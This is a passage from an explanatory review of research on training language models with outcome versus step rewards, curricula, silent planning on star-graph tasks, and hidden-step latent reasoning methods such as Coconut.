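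A learner that can restart from the middle of an attempt can also estimate the chance of success before and after a step, by completing the attempt many times from each point, and reward the step by the difference, called its advantage. Suppose a model gets 37 × 48 right 60% of the time from the start, but only 5% of the time once it has written 37 × 8 = 286. That line gets a reward of −0.55. Jia and colleagues proved that maximizing the total advantage leads to the same best policy as maximizing the original reward, whichever policy supplies the completions. Rewarding each step by the chance of success after it, instead of by the change, can lead to a worse policy. Since a language model can continue from any point in a text, an answer checker is enough to produce step rewards, though this takes extra computation.

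### When the outcome is not a sum

Jia and colleagues' bound assumes that the total reward is a sum of step rewards, but a long calculation usually gives the right answer only if every step is right. Emadi illustrates the difference with a 100-step process in which each step is right 99% of the time. On average, 99 steps are right, but the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

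Ren and Xie proved that when an attempt at an H-step task earns 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, a learner may need on the order of 2^H attempts, even with good coverage of individual steps. For example, random attempts to open a lock with 20 two-way switches try both positions of every switch equally often, so coverage of individual steps is good (C = 2). But only about one attempt in a million opens the lock, and each failure rules out just one combination.

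Giving 0 for every step except the last, which earns 1 if the lock opens, would turn this reward back into a sum but make C enormous. The state before the last step would have to record whether the first 19 switches are right, and random attempts reach the "all right so far" state only once in 524,288 times.

Language models have the same problem, because the state is normally the whole text so far, so two different texts are always two different states. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps is then essentially the same as coverage of whole attempts. Their theorem is most useful where many routes lead to the same situation, as in robotics, and it guarantees much less for a model that writes long chains of thought.

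Letting the learner collect its own attempts helps in some cases. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved a polynomial bound on the number of attempts needed by a learner that explores with only outcome reward. The bound depends on the coverage that the best possible data collection would provide. They also constructed a two-step task in which the reward depends on d unknown numbers. A learner with step rewards needs about d²/ε² attempts, while one with only the total reward needs a number that grows exponentially with d. Credit assignment can therefore be hard even when a task is short.

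Emadi's own theorem describes how later steps blur the effect of earlier ones. If each step preserves at most a fraction η of the statistical signal from the step before, at most η^k remains after k steps. With 10,000 attempts, an initial signal strength of 0.2 and η = 0.85, a learner can assess steps up to about 47 from the end. Ten times as many attempts would extend this by only 14 steps. Running several attempts from the same starting point also has limited value if their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of attempts can't provide more information than ten independent ones.

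This barrier matters less when later steps hide an early mistake by repairing it, because correcting the mistake would not have improved the result much. It is a serious problem when later steps are so unreliable that even a perfect start usually ends in failure, as with a model that has just begun to learn.

### How many examples step labels might save

A polynomial factor can still be large in practice. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Hong Kong, gives a theorem for a related task, learning a verifier that judges whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. The learner trains on chains of n steps, with labels either for every step or for the final answer only. According to the theorem, a learner with step labels needs fewer examples by a factor of order n/ln n, which is about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100.

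The theorem applies only if the chains can come from different sources that give the same answers with the same probabilities but reason differently. Guo's hard case has n such sources. Each has double the usual error rate at one hidden step and slightly lower rates elsewhere, so all have the same overall success rate. Step labels reveal the weak step directly, while a learner with only answer labels has to search for it. If the sources don't differ in this way, step labels give at most a constant-factor advantage.

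As Guo points out, this is compatible with Jia and colleagues' theorem, because their result allows polynomial factors and n/ln n is smaller than n. At 100 steps, the H³ in their bound allows a factor of a million. The two results also concern different tasks, since one learner produces a policy and the other a verifier. Their main assumptions differ too, as Jia and colleagues need additive rewards and good coverage, while Guo needs sources that differ only in their steps.

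The evidence for the exact rate is weak. The two error bounds in Guo's theorem, one for each kind of label, differ only in their logarithms, so they don't by themselves imply a ratio of n/ln n. Guo also measured a ratio of 4.8 on the MATH competition problems. For the average chain of 14.3 steps, the formula gives 5.4, or 4.1 after a correction for mislabeled steps. These values agree reasonably well with the measurement, but a single ratio is equally consistent with many other formulas, including n/3.

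### Learning to follow a chain from final answers

Bounds on the number of examples don't show whether ordinary training would find a good policy. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, analysed the training process itself on a small task. The input lists the links of two separate chains in any order, followed by a starting point, and the model must name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. For example:

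- links: 6→3, 2→8, 4→1, 5→7, 1→6, 8→5
- starting point: 1
- answer: 3, because 1 leads to 6 and 6 leads to 3

The model writes one number after another until it writes the end of either chain, here 3 or 7. It gets a reward of 1 for the correct end and 0 for the other, regardless of the numbers it wrote before that.

If the conjecture used for the cup problem holds, no fixed-depth transformer can solve long versions of this task when it must answer at once. A single layer is enough if the model can write out the chain. But the model would also be rewarded for very inefficient solutions, such as moving back and forth along the right chain thousands of times before reaching its end, so it isn't obvious in advance that training would lead to the direct route.

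To make the mathematics manageable, Ran-Milo and colleagues used a one-layer transformer with a simplified, linear form of attention. They trained only its attention weights, and assumed that training follows the exact average gradient. The model starts out treating all numbers alike, and training preserves this symmetry, so its behaviour depends only on how likely it is to step forward, step backward or switch chains. They assumed that at the start it is slightly more likely to step forward than backward, and has some chance of switching.

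The proof divides attempts according to whether they contain a long jump, meaning a move that changes the distance to the end by two or more. After a long jump, the model is equally likely to finish at either end. If h is the probability of at least one long jump, and q is the probability of a correct answer without one, then:

- probability of a correct answer = (1 − h) × q + h/2

Ran-Milo and colleagues then calculated how this quantity changes with the weights. The gradient makes forward steps more likely and both backward steps and switches less likely, so the model moves towards the direct route. The strength of the gradient depends on where the training examples start.

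A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the model steps forward 80% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random place, after which it has an even chance of answering correctly. One step from the end, a forward step always earns the reward and a jump earns it half the time, a difference of 0.5. Fifty steps from the end, the first forward step matters only if 49 more follow it without a jump. The probability of that is 0.8^49, so a forward first step raises the chance of reward by only about 0.00001. The model would learn almost nothing from such examples. But because it uses the same weights at every position, learning to step forward near the end also makes it better at stepping forward everywhere else.

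The first theorem assumes that a fixed share c of the training examples start within a constant distance of the end. After a training time proportional to n²/(cε²), where n is the length of a chain, the probability of a forward step is at least 1 − ε at every point, even on inputs harder than any in training. The theorem also requires the harder training examples to be much harder than the easy ones, with none in between, but the experiments worked without this restriction. The second theorem assumes that every example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end. The model's behaviour then stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

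Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the prediction on systems of arithmetic equations, where a variable may depend on several others and the model must find the value of one variable. They trained two models with reinforcement learning, rewarding the correct final answer and format. One was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model from Alibaba. The other had a similar design but had previously trained only on worked solutions to simpler versions of the task, which require less reasoning.

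| Starting model | Complexity of training problems | Complexity of test problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15 only | 15 | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 to 15 | 15 | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 to 10 | 15 | 91.6% |
| Trained on simpler worked solutions | 20 only | 20 | 43.15% |
| Trained on simpler worked solutions | 1 to 20 | 20 | 84.77% |
| Trained on simpler worked solutions | 1 to 17 | 20 | 78.68% |

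Both models did better when trained without the hardest problems than when trained only on them. Easy problems still helped substantially in a further experiment that kept the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the amount of training the same, so variety alone doesn't explain the result. Because the kind of reward was the same throughout, these experiments favour the view that poor training conditions, rather than outcome reward itself, hold models back.

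The experiments don't fully match the theory. After training only on hard problems, Qwen still answered correctly about half the time, a much milder failure than the one in the second theorem. However, further training of the same kind was no longer improving its accuracy. Under the first theorem, a model can learn from easy examples alone, but in the experiments, training only on very simple problems failed to prepare models for the hardest ones.

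### Why a sequence of easier tasks can help

Rewarding right answers can also reward wrong reasoning. In parity problems, using the wrong set of positions still gives the right answer on half of all inputs, so half of the attempts that make this mistake earn the full reward.

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, analyzed how this affects learning. Their model can already combine two bits, but initially chooses positions, and when to stop, more or less at random. Suppose the answer depends on three of eight positions. After a correct first choice, the model still has to choose the other two and then stop. With roughly eight options at each of these three steps, it gets them all right about once in 512 attempts. Otherwise, its answer is right half the time, so a correct first choice raises the success rate from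 50% to only about 50.1%. Reliably distinguishing those two rates takes on the order of a million attempts.

A curriculum avoids this by first rewarding the model for solving a one-position problem, then a two-position problem, and so on. At each stage only about one choice is new, and the right choice noticeably affects the success rate. With d bits and k positions that count, Bu and colleagues proved that direct training by a single gradient update needs at least about d^(2k+2) samples. A curriculum with one update per stage needs at most about (k + 1) × d², again ignoring logarithmic factors. In a simulation with eight bits and three positions, the curriculum needed 76 samples and direct training about 1.6 million.

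They also give a general condition under which curricula help this much. If learning a task directly takes N samples, and each of L stages takes about the L-th root of N, the curriculum needs only the sum of the stages' sample counts instead of their product. For example, a task that takes a million samples to learn directly could be split into six stages of ten samples each, or 60 in all. The condition fails if one of the stages is nearly as hard as the whole task.

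However, the result is weaker evidence about pure outcome reward than it may seem, because the correct answers at the early stages are exactly the intermediate results of the full problem. The curriculum therefore gives the learner much the same information as step rewards would. Bu and colleagues' second kind of curriculum supplies the beginning of a correct solution and gradually supplies less of it, which also requires someone to have the steps. In Ran-Milo and colleagues' equation experiments, by contrast, the easy problems were separate and had their own final answers, a kind of curriculum that is much easier to provide in practice.

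### Why reinforcement learning helps after next-token prediction

In these results, the model needs some skill before outcome reward can improve it. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* explains how pretraining on ordinary text might supply that skill. In the paper's theory, the task is to compute the parity of all d input bits. A proportion p of the pretraining examples give the running product after each bit, and the rest give only the answer.

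Through next-token prediction, the model soon learns to write correct long solutions, but it fails to learn the short ones in any reasonable time because they require computing parity in one step. It therefore imitates the mixture of long and short responses, writing a long, correct solution with probability p and otherwise guessing, for an overall accuracy of p + (1 − p)/2.

Developers often have a model choose the most probable token every time instead of picking at random, which can hide what the model has learned in this task. Every long solution starts with the value of the first bit, and so do half of the short answers. After the model writes that value, the odds of continuing rather than stopping are p to (1 − p)/2. If p is below 1/3, stopping is more likely, so the model always stops and its accuracy is no better than chance. In experiments with 50 bits and p = 0.25, transformers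 that chose tokens this way remained at chance after pretraining on more than ten million examples.

Reinforcement learning changes the proportions. Long solutions are always right and short guesses are right half the time. If the model trains only on its own successful attempts, the proportion of long solutions becomes:

- new p = p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

This doubles the odds of a long solution in each round. Starting from 5%, the proportion of long solutions rises to 9.5%, 17.4%, 29.6% and then 45.7%, passing 1/3 in the fourth round. Even starting from 0.1%, it passes 1/3 in nine rounds. In the 50-bit experiments, accuracy rose to 100% after a little reinforcement learning, and responses grew from 1 token to 50.

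The theorem covers a simple linear model and a reward that checks the whole solution, so strictly speaking it isn't a result about outcome reward. The transformer experiments also used a reward for the answer alone. This reward worked with most of the training methods, but one that learns only from successes became unstable when the model sampled its attempts too randomly. The same pattern appeared in a pretrained Llama model with three billion parameters, fine-tuned on school mathematics problems of which only 5% had worked solutions. Reinforcement learning quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned on worked solutions to every problem.

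In this account, reinforcement learning makes the model use a method it has already learned from a few examples but rarely applies, rather than inventing one. If p is zero, the formula keeps it at zero. That supports the complaint that training text leaves out too much reasoning, but it also suggests that a small amount may be enough. The Llama model went further than the formula predicts. After it matched the accuracy of full worked-step training, it kept improving, and its solutions no longer looked like those in the fine-tuning data. It was probably drawing on other knowledge from its pretraining.

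### Following a procedure and choosing one

The theories leave out much of what happens in real training. The analyses of learning use one-layer or linear models, or update only a small part of the network. The comparisons with step rewards mostly assume those rewards are correct, but *VeriGate* notes that the learned models that usually supply them can be badly calibrated.

The choice of tasks is a greater limitation on what these theorems show about planning. In the two-chain task, only one link leads forward from each number, so the model never has to choose between routes. In the parity tasks, the same positions count in every problem, so the model can learn one procedure and repeat it. The theorems explain how a reward for the answer can teach a model to carry out a procedure reliably, but they don't cover problems in which two first moves look equally good and only one leads to the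 goal.

One of Ran-Milo and colleagues' experiments comes closer. They gave their trained Qwen model equations that formed a single chain of dependencies, shuffled so that the order of calculation wasn't obvious. Another language model examined 100 of its correct solutions. In 98 of them, Qwen first traced the chain backwards from the variable in the question, then calculated the values in order. The reward never depended on whether it worked out the order first. But Qwen was already capable before this training, so the experiment doesn't establish whether it learned the strategy from the reward or earlier.

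## Experiments on planning with no written steps

It is easy to construct a problem in which several first moves look equally good and only one leads to the goal. Researchers often use the star-graph task, also called the path-star task. Branches of equal length run outwards from a start node. The model gets a shuffled list of the links, the start, and a target at the end of one branch, and must write the path from start to target. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives this small example:

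```
     ┌→ 9 → 1  → 3
4 ───┼→ 8 → 2  → 7
     └→ 5 → 10 → 6
```

- links, in shuffled order: 2→7, 4→9, 10→6, 1→3, 5→10, 8→2, 4→5, 9→1, 4→8
- start: 4
- target: 7
- answer: 4, 8, 2, 7

Node 4 links to 9, 8 and 5, and nothing about those three nodes shows which is right. To choose, the model has to work backwards from 7, finding that 2 leads to 7 and that 8 leads to 2. It must do this internally, because it has to write the path from the start and has no room for notes. Once it has written 8, it needs no more planning, because only one link leads onward from each node.

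### The copying shortcut

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) introduced the task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* to examine a common suspicion that next-token prediction produces poor planners. They trained each model on up to 200,000 graphs of a single shape, changing the node numbers and the order of links each time. The models were a small transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. All of them fit the training examples, but on new graphs of the same shape they found the right path only about as often as picking a branch at random would, which is half the time with two branches and a fifth with five.

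Bachmann and Nagarajan blame teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier nodes as it learns to predict the next one. In the path "4, 8, 2, 7", the model only has to look up the link that begins with 8 to predict the 2, and the link that begins with 2 to predict the 7. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. To check for it, they gave the models a random first node. In almost every setting, the models followed that branch to its end nearly 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the target.

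Once a model has learned to copy its way along the path, it has nothing more to learn from the 2 and the 7. Only the 8 still requires planning, and as with parity, a nearly correct method gets no credit. Suppose each step of the silent search could be any of four simple operations, only one of them right. A five-step search then has 4^5 = 1,024 possible versions, and only one of them does better than guessing.

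The training data here contain the whole correct path, not just the final answer, but they leave out the planning because the search that finds the path works backwards from its end.

Two changes to the training support this explanation. When the models had to write the path in reverse, as "7, 2, 8, 4", even those trained from scratch could solve the task, because finding each node was then a simple lookup. The other change was teacherless training, in which dummy tokens replace the correct nodes in the model's input. The model has to predict the whole path from the graph and the question, without earlier correct nodes to copy from. In most settings this was so hard that the models couldn't even fit the training data, but on some of the easier graphs they learned the task and could solve new examples. Frydenlund counts 5 successes in 15 experiments. In one of the successful runs, accuracy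 rose first for the nodes nearest the target, which suggests that the model had learned to work backward from the target without being trained on reversed paths.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with fiction. A model might learn to write a resolution that follows from the earlier chapters without learning to plan those chapters around it. They did not test this. Researchers have since found that ordinary language models can plan words in advance, at least over short distances.

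### Why the first node is hard to learn

In 2024, Frydenlund trained models to predict the first node alone, which left them nothing to copy. They still failed in all 11 runs for every number of branches from two to five, so copying is not the whole problem. The first node is hard to learn from the target alone. Copying does its harm indirectly, by preventing the model from learning something about tracing the path from the later nodes.

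Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then showed that small changes make the task learnable under ordinary teacher forcing. Without them, a small transformer failed even on graphs with nine nodes after 100 million fresh examples. Each of these changes produced successes on small graphs:

- hiding some of the correct nodes in the input during training
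- mixing branches of different lengths
- sometimes naming a node partway along the branch as the target
- training on certain branching trees and then testing on stars

According to Frydenlund, they all work because they let the model practise part of the backward search. If the program hides the 8 while the model predicts the 2, the model can find the 2 by stepping back once from 7, which is also the first step in a search for 8. If the target is 2 instead of 7, one step back gives the whole answer. The model learns to plan in that last case even though the copying shortcut is still available.

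None of these methods kept working as the branches became longer and more numerous. But their success on smaller problems shows that next-token prediction can sometimes teach this kind of lookahead, which the stronger reading of Bachmann and Nagarajan's result rules out.

Frydenlund also doubts that planning is what makes the task hard. In one experiment, the model first had to write a list pairing each branch's first node with its last node. This requires no choice between branches, yet only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The models could identify the right sets of nodes and sort them, but couldn't match each first node to its last node. Frydenlund concludes that the difficulty lies in following a chain of links without writing the steps, and warns against treating graph search as a stand-in for search in general.

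That is a fair objection to using star graphs to test high-level planning, since they offer no subgoals and no choice of approach. It matters less for the narrower question of whether a model can plan without written steps. A model that writes nothing down can't choose a first step for the sake of a later one unless it can follow the consequences internally, so a weakness in following chains is also a weakness in this kind of planning.

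Changing what the model has to predict can also help. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models on graphs with two branches of five nodes. Models trained only to predict the next token stayed at 50% accuracy regardless of the amount of data. Models that also had to predict the token after next reached 100% with half a million examples. In the small example above, a model at node 4 would have to predict both the 8 and the 2. It can't get the 2 by copying the node that follows 8, because it hasn't seen the 8 yet, but the 2 is only one link from the target. Huang and colleagues proved, for a simplified two-layer transformer and a very small star, that this training leads the first layer to attend to the target and the second to find the node that links to it.

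At test time their models still wrote one node at a time, so the gain came entirely from the training. The gain varied on other puzzles. On a logic task of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10% to 87% when the model learned to predict seven tokens ahead. On Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a total, it rose only from 60% to 65%. A related method in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a model to predict its own next internal state. It solved close to 100% of star graphs in every layout tested. These experiments added no reasoning to the text. The finished paths already contained enough information, but models trained with ordinary next-token prediction failed to use it.

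### Mixing easy and hard graphs

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, got much better results by changing the mix of training examples. They trained models to take a graph, a start node and a goal node, and output only the next node on a path to the goal. This is answer-only training in the strict sense, with a one-token answer. The graphs had many shapes, and the researchers graded them by lookahead, roughly the number of steps a model must search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. A long path can have a short lookahead if every wrong branch soon reaches a dead end.

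Nearly all randomly generated graphs had a lookahead of one or two, and a model trained on them did poorly even at five. A second, balanced training set had equal numbers of examples at every lookahead up to 20 and was designed so that simple tricks wouldn't work. A transformer with only six layers learned to solve these examples almost perfectly. *The Depth Ceiling* cites this result more cautiously, as at least 15 steps. Another model, trained on lookaheads up to 12, could also solve graphs with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but no higher.

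The researchers found that the network searches by storing, for each node, the set of nodes reachable from it. Each layer joins these sets together. If one layer stores that 1 leads to 3 and that 3 leads to 5, the next can store that 1 leads to 5. The distance covered can therefore double with each layer, so a few layers are enough for a long search.

This is strong evidence that training on answers alone can teach a model to plan silently when the examples cover a suitable range of difficulty, and it fits the proof by Ran-Milo and colleagues that easy examples matter. But the conditions were favorable. The model trained on 883 million examples, on graphs of at most 41 nodes, and each token could use information from both earlier and later tokens, whereas an ordinary language model can use only earlier ones. Larger graphs were harder to learn, and larger models didn't solve the problem. Letting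 the model write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it is stuck and then backs up, made the task easier to teach, but the model still struggled as the graphs grew.

### Training at a single depth

*The Depth Ceiling*, published in April 2026, removed the easy examples. Each training run used star graphs with a fixed number of branches, k, and a fixed depth, m, which is the number of nodes on each branch after the start. (The example above has k = 3 and m = 3.) The model had to output only the first node, immediately, so there was no path to copy. The study was partly about safety, because if models can't plan far ahead silently, they have to write their plans down, where people can read them.

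The researchers began at depth three, because at depth two a model can succeed by naming the node next to the target. They tried 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. If a model learned the task with any of these branch counts, they reset it to its original weights and trained it at the next depth, so it couldn't build on what it had learned from shallower graphs.

Accuracy can't be compared directly across different numbers of branches, since guessing is right half the time with two branches and a tenth of the time with ten. The study therefore uses a skill score:

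- skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 1. An accuracy of 70% is a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten.

A depth counts as within a model's capacity if, for at least one number of branches, the model scores so well that guessing would match it at most once in 100,000 tests. With ten branches and 100 test questions, a model needs 26 correct answers, while guessing would average 10. A score of 26 is a skill of only 0.18, so a model can pass while getting most questions wrong. This leniency made no difference for the models trained on the task, because every success had a skill of at least 0.96 and every failure at the depths where they got stuck had a skill close to 0.

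| Model | Training examples | Greatest depth learned | Numbers of branches learned at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | 100,000 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 2, 3, 5, 10 |

GPT-4o planned only two levels deeper than the tiny transformer. Adding layers to that transformer or widening it didn't help, and a 32-layer version still failed at depth four. The larger models were better mainly at handling many branches.

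The researchers couldn't train OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the task, so they put three solved examples in the prompt and turned off its written reasoning. It stayed above chance up to depth seven. The lenient threshold does matter here, because the model's skill was nearly perfect at depth four but had fallen to between 0.36 and 0.76 at depth six, so it had only some ability left at depth seven. With no examples in the prompt, it reached depth five. Stronger models have come out since, so depth seven may not be the current limit.

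The exact depths are probably less certain than the table suggests. GPT-4o learned depth five with three branches and with five, but not with four, which looks more like luck than a difference in difficulty. Frydenlund found that success on modified versions of the task could vary seemingly at random between runs. The training sets were also small, especially GPT-4o's, which had only 100 examples. According to the study, more data might increase the maximum depth, but this is unlikely because performance drops so abruptly from one depth to the next.

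Frydenlund's earlier experiments provide some independent support for the small transformer's limit. Their smallest graphs had a depth of four by this measure. Small transformers failed on these graphs both when trained on two million examples to predict only the first node and when trained on 100 million fresh examples of the whole path. Bachmann and Nagarajan's task also started at depth four, one level beyond what the small transformer could learn, which explains why they saw complete failure where *The Depth Ceiling* reports some success.

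### Discovering a strategy and executing it

Models trained directly on graphs of depth six, seven or eight did no better than guessing, but Qwen3-32B, trained only at depth five, stayed above chance up to depth eight. In the detailed results, GPT-4o reached depth nine, although the abstract gives eight as the maximum. So a model can solve some problems at depths where training directly on such problems fails.

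The difference is between discovering a strategy and executing it. At first, the model learns to name any neighbour of the starting node, which is no better than guessing. To improve on that, it has to learn the whole backward search, because a search that stops one step short still doesn't identify the right neighbour. The models that succeeded jumped abruptly from guessing to near-perfect accuracy. In its failed runs, the small transformer memorized the training graphs instead. Once a model has learned the strategy, it only has to repeat the same step again to handle a deeper graph.

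The mistakes on deeper graphs fit this account. In 95% of its errors, Qwen2.5-7B named a later node on the correct branch instead of the first, such as 2 instead of 8 in the example above. It had traced the path back from the target but stopped too early. On graphs with several branches, the small transformer's attention also moved from the target back towards the start over successive layers.

Saparov and colleagues' balanced examples made the strategy easier to discover, since a model could learn to take one step back before it had to take two. *The Depth Ceiling* deliberately removed this progression from easier to harder examples.

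Writing out the steps also avoids the problem. In a control experiment, the researchers trained models to write the search before the answer, so the output for the example above would be "7, 2, 8". All the Qwen models learned this within about 20 training updates and were nearly perfect even at depth 20, the deepest tested. The small transformer also solved most settings, but it failed on some graphs with five or ten branches.

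The researchers then removed the written steps gradually, as Bai and colleagues had done for multiplication. With two branches, the small transformer learned to solve depth six without writing any steps, twice the depth it had reached when trained only on answers. A lack of capacity therefore can't explain why answer-only training failed at depths four to six with two branches. With more branches, the transformer still got no further than depth three, and the researchers suspect it was too small for those problems.

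In theory, how far a transformer can look ahead grows exponentially with its number of layers. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a transformer with k layers, for k of at least 3, can look ahead 1 + 2^(k − 3) steps, which is 33 steps for eight layers. The construction lets tokens use information from later in the input, so it doesn't apply directly to the eight-layer network in *The Depth Ceiling*. The paper also proves that gradient-based training can find a search method, but only for a two-layer transformer that learns from written searches arranged in a suitable curriculum.

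### How much harsher this is than ordinary training

Real training rarely resembles a set of equally hard puzzles with one-token answers. Ordinary text contains both short and long inferences. Real problems also often contain clues, such as a road that heads in roughly the right direction, whereas the nodes in a star graph have random numbers and all the branches look alike. Developers also normally let a model write out its reasoning when they want it to solve a hard problem.

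*The Depth Ceiling* describes star graphs as a lower bound on difficulty because the task is simple and the solution repeats one operation. That is true of carrying out the search, but learning to do it may be harder than learning many realistic tasks, because there is no partial success to build on. The paper acknowledges that clues in real problems might let models avoid some of the difficulty.

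The large models already had some of this ability before any training on star graphs. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o had a skill of up to 0.35 at depth four, so it had acquired some silent lookahead from its earlier training. Fine-tuning on 100 answers per setting made it almost perfect at that depth and able to learn the next depth. In this case, answer-only training seems to have strengthened an existing ability more than it created a new one.

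Training on answers alone can work far better when the model has memorized the graph. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had a model memorize the individual links of one fixed star graph of up to 50,000 nodes, instead of listing a new graph in every question. They then trained it to name the first node for 75% of the branches and tested it on the rest. It was right up to 100% of the time on paths of six to ten steps, even though it never saw the intermediate nodes of a path in order. However, all the paths in a given graph had the same length.

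Memorizing the links had moved the network's internal representations of nodes on the same branch close together, even though most of those nodes never appeared side by side in training. The network could then find the first node by picking the neighbour of the start whose representation was closest to the target's, without tracing every link. When the researchers froze these representations, the models failed.

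This method depends on knowing the graph in advance, so it doesn't help with a new one. But it suggests that a model might plan without written steps much better over familiar material than the star-graph results imply. Noroozizadeh and colleagues caution that their evidence comes only from symbolic tasks, and that studies of reasoning without written steps in natural language have had mixed results.

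## Experiments that give models extra hidden steps

In most of the star-graph experiments, a model had to choose its first step in a single forward pass. Running extra passes between the question and the answer could let it compute more without writing any reasoning. If too little computation is the main obstacle to learning from answers, extra passes should remove that obstacle.

### Feeding activations back as input

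A language model normally uses the output of its last layer, called a hidden state, to pick a token, which becomes its next input. In GPT-2, this reduces a list of 768 numbers to a single word or fragment. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut, a method that skips this reduction and uses the hidden state itself as the next input. After a fixed number of these hidden steps, the model goes back to producing text.

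Each hidden step builds on the result of the one before, as written steps do. Hidden steps also have an advantage in training because gradients can pass through hidden states. Training on the error in the final answer could therefore, in principle, improve every step that led to it. Gradients can't pass through the choice of a written token, because a tiny change to the weights usually doesn't change which token the model picks.

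Hao and colleagues found that hidden steps trained only from the answers didn't improve GPT-2's accuracy. When trained on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems, the model solved 42.9% with written steps, 16.5% with no steps, and 14.4% with hidden steps. The hidden steps didn't help on two sets of logic puzzles either, and on one of them, ProntoQA, they cut accuracy from 93.8% to 52.4%.

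### Why the answer alone did not train the steps

Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, repeated this comparison and looked for the cause. They gave GPT-2 six hidden steps and trained it on about 386,000 GSM8K-style problems, with a loss that depended only on the answer. They also tested Llama 3.2 1B, which is about ten times as large, and used another task, ProntoQA, which requires following a chain of logical rules.

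| Training | GPT-2, word problems | Llama 1B, word problems | ProntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 43.1% | 60.2% | 80.8% |
| Hidden steps, trained from answers | 18.3% | 33.8% | 78.6% |
| No steps | 18.7% | 33.0% | 78.6% |

Llama's gain of 0.8 points equals about 11 more correct answers on the roughly 1,300 test questions, which could easily be chance. All the GPT-2 runs started from a model already trained on written solutions, so GPT-2 had learned the necessary arithmetic but failed to do it without writing out the steps.

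Chen and colleagues identified two problems. They found the first by measuring the gradient at each hidden state, which indicates how much a small change in that state would affect the error. The gradient was large at the first state and small at the other five. They compare this to "gradient starvation", in which a network finds an easy way to reduce its error and then has little gradient left for learning anything harder. The network has an easy way here because it can look directly at the question when it answers, without passing anything along the chain of hidden states. However, the measurement doesn't establish whether the small gradients caused the network to ignore its later hidden states or the reverse. If a network already ignores those states, changing them hardly affects the answer, so their gradients will be small.

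The second problem is that the hidden states drifted during training, away from the region where the network represents the text of written steps. This drift could be harmless, since a network might develop its own way of encoding the steps. To check, Chen and colleagues trained a separate decoder to reconstruct each written step from the matching hidden state. The decoder recovered less from states trained on answers than from states trained with the help of written steps.

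### Replacing written steps one at a time

The method that did work, which Hao and colleagues introduced for Coconut, starts from worked solutions. One of the training problems says that out of 600 employees, 30% got a promotion and 10% got a bonus, and asks how many got neither. The written solution is:

- 600 × 30 / 100 = 180
- 600 × 10 / 100 = 60
- 180 + 60 = 240
- 600 − 240 = 360

In the first stage, a hidden step replaces the first line, and the model has to write the rest. The model needs the 180 to write the third line, so an error in that line provides a signal about what the hidden step should have computed. Each later stage replaces one more line, until the model writes only the answer. The loss never specifies what a hidden state should contain, but before the last stage it includes written lines that depend on the hidden states.

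Chen and colleagues tested several versions of this method on GPT-2:

| Training with hidden steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hidden steps added in stages, no written steps | 18.7% |
| Written steps replaced in stages | 31.2% |
| The same, without resetting the optimizer | 24.7% |
| Replaced in stages, with reconstruction | 34.9% |
| The same, with two hidden states per step | 39.1% |
| Reconstruction without stages | 18.2% |

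Replacing written steps in stages closed about half of the gap between no steps and written steps. The first row indicates that the gain came from the written lines, not from adding hidden steps gradually. But about half of the gain depended on clearing the optimizer's running averages of past gradients at each stage, which raised accuracy from 24.7% to 31.2%. The optimizer is the program that adjusts the weights, and its averages are out of date once the task changes.

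*SIM-CoT* (2025) counters drift by training a second network alongside the model to write out the original step from the hidden state, which keeps the hidden states decodable. This reconstruction added 3.7 points with one hidden state per step and 7.9 with two. It added nothing without the stages, because a state can contain the right information without the model using it to find the answer.

Another way to limit drift is to pull each hidden state towards the average representation of the tokens in the written step. This reduced the staged method's accuracy to 23.2%. Chen and colleagues say that averaging loses too much information, but a model given the exact averages scored 41.2%, nearly as high as with written steps. Producing the averages was probably a bigger problem than the information lost by averaging.

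The same result is an exception to their broader conclusion that the information recoverable from hidden states limits accuracy. The decoder recovered less from these states than from the ones trained only on answers, but the model was more accurate (23.2% compared with 18.3%).

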